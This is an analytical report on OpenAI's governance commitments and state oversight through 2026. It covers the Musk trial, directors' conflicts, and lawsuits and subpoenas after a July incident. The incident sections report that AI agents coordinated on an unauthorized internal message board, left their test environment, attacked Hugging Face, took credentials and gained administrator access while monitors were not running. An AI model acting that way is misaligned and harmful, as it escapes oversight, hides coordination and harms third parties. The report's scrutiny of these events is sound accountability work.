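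The older framework was also out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, six months before the restructuring. It did not mention that the Foundation and the company were now separate bodies, or that the Foundation's safety committee could stop a release. The omission does not breach the 2025 commitments, because they do not require OpenAI to write the committee's powers into its safety policies, but it suggests that the company had been slow to build those powers into its everyday procedures.

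### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, more than a year before the Recapitalization. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026 before federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, claimed that his early donations had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached it and enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Fortune (2026), he asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to unwind the for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board.

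Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Musk had donated $38 million, less than the $44 million in earlier accounts. He repeatedly told jurors, "You can't steal a charity," and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. In closing arguments, he said the Foundation controlled the company in name only, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given the money without conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

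The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so he could not recover for a breach he knew about before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to resolve this question before trial and left it to the jury.

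On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict, Michigan Public (2026) reported. When the jury finished, she was already hearing evidence on remedies from an expert for Musk, who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

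William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, said the decision was "substantive", not technical. It was a real defeat for Musk, but it gives OpenAI little protection from the attorneys general. Neither state was a party to the case, and the court did not decide whether OpenAI's early assets belonged to a charitable trust, whether anyone misused them, or whether a judge could still unwind the structure. Bonta, California's attorney general, also has ten years to sue over charitable assets, so the time-limit defense that beat Musk would be much weaker against him.

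### What the trial revealed about the safety committee

In November 2025, a profile of Zico Kolter in Fortune (2025) described his oversight as a key part of the agreements with California and Delaware. On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified at the trial about the committee's two formal requests for a delay and said the committee had met no pushback.

This is the best public evidence that the committee does its job, but the published accounts omit which models were delayed, how long the delays lasted, and when the committee requested them. Kolter already led the committee in 2024, so both delays could have come before the attorneys general's terms existed. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee asks only for what the company is willing to give.

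Kolter also testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, as Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026). He listed teams for guardrails, alignment and preparedness, among others, and said that some of the work of two disbanded safety teams had continued elsewhere. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they get most of their information from the staff whose work they review. That information can also go out of date quickly. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team shortly before the July attack.

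Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony that was less helpful to OpenAI. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders did not see the Foundation as an overseer. The question was about research, and Taylor was right on that, since the agreements don't require the Foundation to do any. But if he had thought of the Foundation as a safety overseer, he would probably have mentioned the committee.

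The trial did not settle how far the committee's authority extends, which depends partly on what "safety and security" means in the unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026, and in September Not For Private Gain was still asking whether the committee had reviewed it.

Some of the testimony concerned allegations that nobody proved. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, answered questions based on events that Molo expected to establish. In one hypothetical, Altman had released a GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The jury did not decide whether this had happened, so an attorney general who wanted to use the allegation as evidence of a pattern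 would still have to prove it.

### Directors' outside interests

The day Kolter testified, Molo showed the court a list of Altman's investments in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company with no revenue. Altman also held $633 million in Stripe, a payments company, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on aging.

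Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the two companies signed an agreement in 2024, and that he did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the companies discussed a larger deal. Molo also accused him of leading talks over a 2024 content partnership with Reddit, in which he then held a large stake. Altman replied that the board was to approve the final terms and that other people were in the room with him.

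The size of a stake is a poor guide to how serious a conflict is. Altman's share of Cerebras, the chip company, was worth only $3.2 million, although Reuters put OpenAI's deal with it at $10 billion and *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at $20 billion. Helion is the more troubling case, because it has yet to sell anything and a big customer could greatly increase its value. Recusal keeps the chief executive from voting on a deal or signing it, but the board had already heard his recommendation.

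Altman's investments do not breach the promise in paragraph 15 that most of the company's directors will be independent, because he is an employee and already counts as not independent. They are more relevant to paragraph 16, under which OpenAI must maintain robust conflict-of-interest policies and appoint only independent members to the audit, pay and nomination committees. OpenAI has not published its conflict policy or confirmed who sits on those committees, so Altman's account of his recusals is the best public evidence of how the policy works.

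The other directors' business ties bear more directly on independence. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run financial companies that are also OpenAI customers. The coalition Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors that summer as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six also sat on the company's board. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15, but accepted that OpenAI meets it if only employees and managers count as dependent. Because the company's board decides which ties matter, a state would have to show that the board's decision was unreasonable or dishonest.

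Other officials raised similar questions at about the same time. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives had asked Altman about OpenAI's conflict policies the week before. On the day Molo showed the list, ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before its expected share offering. Bonta and Jennings were not among the ten.

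### The May letter and the June subpoena

EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta on May 6, during the trial but before Altman or Kolter had testified. The coalition claimed that OpenAI had withheld important facts in 2025 and argued that the Foundation's assets might never have been fully counted. Citing Altman's texts with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, it also questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It asked Bonta for the independent valuation and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum were protecting the charity's assets.

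The request for a review was the more practical of the two. Bonta could start one under his existing powers without reopening the restructuring, and he could begin with the meetings under paragraph 18. An independent valuation would cost money, and the memorandum does not require the Foundation to pay for it. Five months later, the coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* quoted the letter but cited no answer from Bonta. His office may have acted on the letter anyway, since it will not confirm investigations and would probably not announce that it had opened one.

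Other states were acting by then. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, alleging deceptive practices and harm to the state's residents. On June 12, days after OpenAI confidentially filed for a share offering, New York's attorney general served it with a subpoena as part of an investigation by 42 states (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). The subpoena demanded documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and the company's models and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating and would "engage constructively".

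The 42-state investigation is about consumer protection, so it overlaps with the 2025 commitments mainly on the promise to reduce risks to teenagers. The documents it obtains could still help California and Delaware. For example, a message about delaying a feature to protect children might show how executives weighed safety against revenue. But the states would need permission to share what they received, and a subpoena about advertising is unlikely to produce the safety committee's papers.

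### Where the evidence came from

Very little of what the public learned in these months came from the reporting the attorneys general negotiated. Kolter's testimony and the list of Altman's investments came from a private lawsuit Musk filed before the agreements existed. The change on the tax form came from a filing that every large charity must make. The February complaint and the comparison of the two frameworks came from campaigners who read documents OpenAI had published, partly because SB 53 required it to. Journalists then brought most of these findings to a wider audience and got OpenAI's replies.

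The attorneys general may have known much more than has been made public. By late July 2026, the company's executives should have been available for about three quarterly meetings with each office, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee for at least one. According to Not For Private Gain, nothing about how often they met or what they discussed is public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the meetings were thorough or perfunctory. California's lawyers could have heard about the delayed models months before the trial, or could have questioned Altman's recusals and been satisfied with the answers. Executives may also be more candid in private.

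The states cannot count on another trial like this one. Musk could pay for years of litigation and had a commercial reason to do so. The verdict may discourage other donors, whose claims would face the same time limit. Discovery also dealt mainly with earlier years, since the lawsuit was mostly about how OpenAI had changed between 2015 and 2023. Kolter's few sentences on the committee were almost incidental to the case.

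Outsiders monitored OpenAI most effectively when they could use documents it had to publish or facts that a court required to be disclosed. They could not observe events inside the company as they happened. On May 12, while Kolter and Taylor were testifying about OpenAI's safety arrangements, the company's AI agents began exchanging messages on an unauthorized board inside its systems, but the public did not learn of this until August.

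## The Hugging Face incident and the states' response, July to December 2026

The first serious test of the 2025 commitments came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had begun using the message board in May. About 1,200 agents had used it and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems and gained administrator access.

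### Who knew what, and when

The dates up to August come mainly from the coalition's chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin using the message board | An OpenAI team noticed in May but did not see its significance |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that stopping the test "was not required" | OpenAI staff |
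| July 4–7 | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | OpenAI staff |
| Mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend | Hugging Face; OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, though not yet OpenAI's part in it |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible and that the safety committee will oversee its investigation | The public; also the committee and both attorneys general, if they did not know already |
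| August 5 | Politico reports on the message board | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research publish their own investigation | The public |
| By September 4 | Bonta announces a formal investigation | California's attorney general is seeking records |
| September 30 | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI | California's attorney general is demanding records |
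| November 2 | Baker reports that Delaware has served a subpoena | Delaware's attorney general is demanding records |
| November 16 | California sues | The public learns that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times |

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for two months, but the company discovered the attack because the victim noticed it. A less capable victim might have taken much longer to notice. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal holding Medicare data, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

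Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier problems. If only the engineers received the reports, Kolter would not have learned of the problems through his right to see what the company's board receives.

Outsiders also do not know whether OpenAI warned either attorney general before July 21. The 2025 commitments did not clearly require it to. The 21-day notices cover only corporate changes, and California decided that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The remaining channel was the private quarterly meetings. At least one with each office should have taken place between May and July, but executives could have raised the problem only if their staff had told them about it.

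### Staff decisions and directors' duties

Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general had obtained promises about these kinds of decisions, such as how closely to supervise an untested model and when to resume testing after a failure. The coalition is right that these were safety decisions, but it is less clear that any of the promises applied to the people who made those decisions.

The rule about considering only the mission binds the company's directors, but engineers and incident responders seem to have made the decisions on June 27 and July 7. If no director knew about those decisions, OpenAI could reply that no director had weighed revenue against safety. The committee's best-known power, to halt a model's release, would not have helped either, because OpenAI had not released these models.

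Paragraph 9 of the California memorandum is more useful to the state. It makes the committee responsible for overseeing safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and testing an experimental model is part of developing it. An attorney general could therefore ask what the committee had done to oversee testing before July. The answer might support a claim that the directors had failed to monitor a central risk, like the claim against Blue Bell's directors after the listeria outbreak. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check models' written reasoning, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". To build a case against the directors, Jennings would need to know whether the committee had ever asked if those monitors covered experimental models.

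OpenAI was more cautious in August, when it decided that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. It paused a significant number of training and testing workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, and said it would update the framework. On August 28 it restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for this caution but objected that the framework was supposed to set out the safeguards before a model reached that level. The coalition's account attributes the pause to the company and does not mention any decision by the committee.

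### The one-year deadlines

On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it also announced that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Because they joined both, neither counted toward the promise of a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In its September review, the coalition listed that promise as still to be determined.

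OpenAI fulfilled the promise by appointing Paul Christiano on September 9. The appointment counts as compliance whatever the motive, which may have been publicity. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the timing looked like a "PR move" during an uproar over safety. The deadline probably helped, because OpenAI had to appoint somebody by late October and, after July, had a strong reason to choose a person with a background in AI safety. The state did not have to argue about what the promise meant or go to court.

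The first annual report on the mission was also due. The company had not published it by the coalition's September review, and it is unclear whether it had done so by early December. Bonta's lawyers did not raise the matter in the introduction to their complaint, which they filed less than three weeks after the coalition's suggested deadline.

A third annual requirement, in paragraph 21, is that directors who sit on both boards take training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain presumed that OpenAI had complied, but noted that nobody would expect a public announcement. An attorney general could check by asking for the attendance list.

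### The advocates' assessments

Both main public reviews of OpenAI's first year after the restructuring came from campaigners who had opposed it or wanted stricter terms. The reviews' sources are mostly public and easy to check, but their ratings are opinions based on information that OpenAI largely controls.

The September review by Not For Private Gain is the more careful of the two. It rated 13 commitments compliant or presumed compliant, three "potentially noncompliant" and one, on reducing risks to teenagers, "partially compliant". It left the other three open and found no definite breach. The incident affected its rating on the mission-only rule, but the coalition could not connect the attack to any director's decision.

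The review also raised questions about charitable spending, which the attorneys general might find easier to pursue than the safety issues. In June, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If OpenAI's for-profit company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation may have spent charitable money on the company's public relations. An attorney general could investigate this by reading budgets and emails, without judging technical questions about AI.

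OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied the whole stake, it would lose more than a fifth of its estimated 22.3% holding, while other investors would lose nothing. A gift of ordinary shares is not on the memorandum's 21-day list, so California might have to rely on general charity law to stop it.

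*OpenAI Report Card*, which EyesOnOpenAI published in October, gives harsher grades. On control, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent. On safety, it points out that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years. It also says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly. That overstates the text, because the Foundation's own board decides what support to ask for. The report card is more persuasive on the overlap between the two boards.

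### Letters and subpoenas

Several states acted after the incident, including some that had no agreement with OpenAI. Fifteen states sent it a preservation letter, which asks a company to keep documents that could become evidence. Such a letter is easy to send, and a judge can penalize a company that destroys evidence after receiving one. The precaution was sensible because OpenAI had already accidentally wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the crashed server in July. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. These actions were separate from the 42-state consumer investigation that began in June.

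Bonta's office had opened its formal investigation by early September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described an inquiry into incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models, and said the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The subpoena sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

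Bonta served this subpoena about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. That is quick for a state investigation, but in that time OpenAI paused training, restarted it and published its own account of what went wrong. If the memorandum had included a right to inspect records after a serious incident, his lawyers could have started in July.

The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating, and on October 14 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Federal investigators have more staff than either state office, but they are enforcing consumer protection law, so they have no particular reason to ask whether the Foundation's directors did their jobs.

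Baker reported Delaware's subpoena on November 2, more than three months after OpenAI's announcement. If it covers the safety committee's minutes, or messages between engineers and directors in June and July, it could produce evidence about the 2025 commitments that California's consumer lawyers would not necessarily look for. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that those records were outside Jennings's power, because she has the clearest authority over the Foundation's directors.

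### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court, nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement. The complaint names both the Foundation and the company and refers to them together as "OpenAI". It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers or interferes with the community as a whole.

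In the deception claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards from them and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state's lawyers call the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blame a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Johnson (2026) highlighted this passage in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

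OpenAI's own publications make this claim easier to prove. Its August report supplies many of the facts, and its admission about the monitors is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight. The state still has to show that the earlier statements were likely to mislead people. OpenAI may point to its years of published warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, but Bonta's lawyers use the same warnings to argue that it knew the danger.

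The nuisance claim is less certain. Under California law, a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI can argue that the July attack injured only one company, which could bring its own lawsuit. In its complaint, the state also describes attacks on software databases, public information websites and foreign health records, and argues that a future loss of control could endanger anything connected to the internet. A judge would have to decide how likely such an event is before ordering OpenAI to change how it tests models.

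According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the 80-plus cases may have been trivial. Even so, the public knew of far fewer cases than OpenAI had counted internally.

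Bonta's lawyers say they still lack details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". They allege that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. They could have just asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but suing lets them use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery is slower, but it covers more than a single subpoena does and gives them a judge to settle disputes.

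The state wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, action to end the alleged nuisance, and the profits from the practices it says were unlawful. Those profits may be hard to calculate, because the attacking models were still experimental. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, each would owe about $44 million. Both amounts are small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the order matters much more than the penalties.

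### Why the suit does not rely on the memorandum

The complaint's first page cites only the two consumer and nuisance statutes, and its introduction does not mention the memorandum or the safety committee. Even if Bonta's lawyers use the memorandum as evidence, they are not suing for breach of it.

The state had good reasons to use the Unfair Competition Law. The law applies to the company even though it never signed the memorandum. The state can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did, without proving what a director was thinking. Using this law also avoids the dispute over whether California or Delaware law governs the Foundation, and it let the state use its better-funded consumer lawyers.

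A claim under the memorandum would also have been risky. Its most relevant commitments concern the company's directors and the safety committee, but the known facts are mostly about engineers. If a judge had ruled that paragraph 8 requires only that a rule appear in the company's certificate, California would have lost much of its most important safety promise in the first case to test it. By leaving the memorandum out, Bonta could still argue in a case with better evidence that paragraph 8 requires more.

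But the obstruction allegations arguably describe a breach that he could have pleaded. Paragraph 18 requires OpenAI to give "timely information about its operations" in connection with its meetings with the attorney general's office. If OpenAI gave evasive answers in those meetings about how often it had lost control of its agents, it may have breached that requirement. The complaint's introduction discusses subpoenas, not meetings, and does not specify whether OpenAI disclosed the figure of more than 80 in response to a subpoena or otherwise. If the meetings had been working well, the office should have needed to subpoena less information.

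Naming the Foundation as a defendant requires it to take part in discovery, so the state can ask for the committee's minutes and question Kolter under oath. A judge could also include the Foundation in an order, for example by requiring the committee to approve OpenAI's testing safeguards. But any penalties against the Foundation would come from money meant for charity, which Bonta also has a duty to protect. He could avoid that by collecting penalties only from the company.

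None of this prevents a later claim. The memorandum reserves the attorney general's other rights, and the deadlines for contract and charity claims are years away. If discovery showed that directors knew about the June warnings and let testing continue for commercial reasons, Bonta could ask to add claims to this lawsuit, or Jennings could use similar evidence in Delaware.

### OpenAI's response

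Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

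The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing. OpenAI could use evidence like this to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to setup errors involving an outside vendor and considers OpenAI's more serious in scope and sophistication. Following common practice is also a weak defense against a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions.

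OpenAI's argument about openness is stronger. Its detailed report on the incident gave the state much of its case, and the complaint dismisses its public accounts as "self-serving". Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. But OpenAI chose what to include in those accounts, and Bonta's lawyers say they received redacted messages when they asked for more. A company that wants credit for openness would do better to give the regulator the underlying records, confidentially if necessary.

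In a newsletter on November 22, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's answer was probably not due before the middle of December.

### Three dismissed researchers

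On October 9, nine days after Bonta's subpoena, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

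The public cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company may have legitimate reasons to control information about unreleased models, especially ones that can carry out cyberattacks. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the state investigations.

The dismissals could still make it harder for the states to learn about problems. The best witnesses to a safety decision are the employees who worked on it, and the three dismissed researchers said in a letter that they feared their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Employees who read about the case may not realize that SB 53 protects certain reports to the attorney general but does not clearly protect conversations with a private evaluator. Bonta and Jennings could reduce that risk by publishing a simple way for OpenAI staff to contact their offices.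 They could also subpoena the three researchers, whose confidentiality agreements would not normally excuse them from testifying.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) would send staff to work inside the company. The arrangement is the closest thing OpenAI has to a monitor, but OpenAI itself agreed on the terms with the assessors, and neither attorney general appointed them.

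The first projects are short and fairly narrow. Transluce will spend six weeks on-site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will send six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models during training, testing and use inside OpenAI to undermine the controls on them or their successors. They will also study whether people could detect a model's reasoning about such attempts.

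Apollo's work could help California, since the lawsuit is partly about whether OpenAI could see what its agents were doing. If Apollo found that monitoring still missed serious misbehavior in early 2027, Bonta could use that finding to argue for a court order. A favorable report would help OpenAI argue that it had already fixed the problem.

The assessors' value to outsiders depends on what they may publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Apollo has now secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused to let Apollo's staff see something important, Apollo could at least tell readers that it had been refused access.

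Many safety researchers were disappointed because they thought the program fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had said he would give outside researchers, NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, made the same criticism but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He noted that OpenAI had presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of September 12.

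Because the program is voluntary, OpenAI can decline to renew it. The announced projects concern the behavior of models and the quality of OpenAI's tests, so they would probably not reveal whether the safety committee had read a warning or whether directors had discussed the cost of a delay. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI to add those subjects to a later phase and to send them the assessors' full reports. Bonta could also make independent assessment, with reports to his office, a condition of settling the lawsuit. If a judge entered that settlement as a consent decree, OpenAI could no longer end the assessments on its own.

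## The planned share offering and the commitments that can lapse

Bonta's bargaining power in any settlement talks will depend partly on how soon OpenAI wants to go public. A company preparing to go public has to tell investors about serious lawsuits and would usually rather settle them first. But a public offering is also when the 2025 commitments are most likely to weaken without anyone breaking them. Companies often rewrite their charters, contracts and board rules before going public, and several of the commitments depend on those documents or on the judgment of OpenAI's directors.

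### Where the offering stands

On October 28, 2025, the day the restructuring closed, Sam Altman told reporters that a stock market listing was "the most likely path" for OpenAI because it would need so much capital, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Quartz (2026) reported that the company lost $38.5 billion that year on revenue of $13.07 billion.

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed listing documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had not chosen a date and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Fortune, 2026). Later that month it was leaning toward waiting until 2027 and hoped for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In September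 Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the recent safety incidents (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

OpenAI has not said publicly what will happen to the Foundation's rights in the offering. In its September review, the Not For Private Gain coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive. The coalition knew of no amendments to the company's charter since the restructuring. Federal rules generally let a company keep its draft prospectus confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so the public may not get an answer until shortly before the sale.

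The offering may not trigger the 21-day notice to the attorneys general either. Selling ordinary shares is not on the list of changes that require notice, and it does not affect who appoints the directors. They would get formal notice only if the offering came with a listed change, such as a reduction in the Class N rights. But staff in both offices could ask for the draft prospectus and any new charter at their next quarterly meeting with the company, or subpoena both documents.

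Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation's approval for new stock that votes on directors, but exempts some uses of Class B stock. The memorandum does not explain what Class B holders can vote on, so the state's lawyers should also check the exception against the company's charter.

### Changes that need not break a promise

| Commitment | What could change | What the state would learn |
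|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's control and veto rights (paragraphs 2 and 7) | The Foundation gives up its Class N shares | 21 days' notice, if this counts as a change of control or requires a charter amendment |
| Headquarters in California (paragraph 1) | The directors decide that the mission or their legal duties require a move | 21 days' notice, in California only |
| Independent majority on the company's board (paragraph 15) | The board counts a director with business ties as independent | Nothing, unless it asks |
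| The safety committee's right of approval (paragraph 9) | The company and the Foundation amend their contract | A prompt copy of any material amendment, and advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority |
| The mission-only rule on "safety and security" (paragraph 8) | OpenAI treats a decision as falling outside those words | Nothing, unless it asks |

### Giving up the Class N shares

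Under paragraph 2 of the California memorandum, the Foundation controls the company only "so long as" it holds Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. The veto rights in paragraph 7 would end at the same time, so directors who gave up the shares would break neither paragraph. When the deal closed, the Delaware Department of Justice announced that the nonprofit would "retain control and oversight" of the company. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's description of its structure includes a time limit.

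The directors might have a respectable reason for giving up the Foundation's control. OpenAI's bankers might advise that investors would pay 5% more for a company that no charity controlled. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that would add about $11 billion to the value of the Foundation's estimated 22.3% stake. The directors could argue that $11 billion of medical research would do more for humanity than keeping a power they did not expect to use.

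The memorandum does not define "change of control", so OpenAI might also argue that it owed the states no notice because no single shareholder among thousands would gain control. This argument looks weak, since the Foundation would lose its power to choose the whole board.

An attorney general who received notice could object, mainly under charity law and the directors' duties in paragraph 5. A charity may not give up a valuable asset, such as control of OpenAI, for less than it is worth. Jennings would be better placed to sue, and because the two boards overlap, a judge might make the directors prove that the exchange was fair. The directors could still win if they had documented their reasons carefully and obtained a full price.

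The safety committee's right to halt a release does not depend on the Class N shares, so it would formally survive. But the Foundation could no longer replace company directors who ignored the committee, and would have to sue them or the company instead.

The mission-only rule would become easier to delete if the Foundation no longer held Class N shares. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, the rule is in Article III of the company's certificate of incorporation, and the Foundation can veto changes to that article only while it holds those shares. Without the veto, the company's board and a majority of its stockholders could probably remove the rule. California could sue under paragraph 8, but OpenAI would reply that it had promised only that the certificate contained the rule in October 2025.

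### Changing the safety terms

Before the restructuring, the law professor Michael Dorff argued that putting commitments in the company's charter would make them "public and durable". The mission-only rule is public, but it will last only as long as the Foundation's directors want to keep it. If they agreed to weaken it, OpenAI could argue that the states were not entitled to 21 days' notice, because the notice list covers changes to the mission but not to this rule. The states could answer that the rule is part of how the charter sets out the mission.

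The committee's right of approval is in a private contract, which the company and the Foundation can amend by agreement. Because the two boards share directors, largely the same people would be negotiating for both sides. An amendment that narrowed the committee's role should require advance notice under paragraph 11. But OpenAI could claim that the amendment changed only what the company must submit for approval, not the committee's authority. California might then receive a copy only after both sides had signed.

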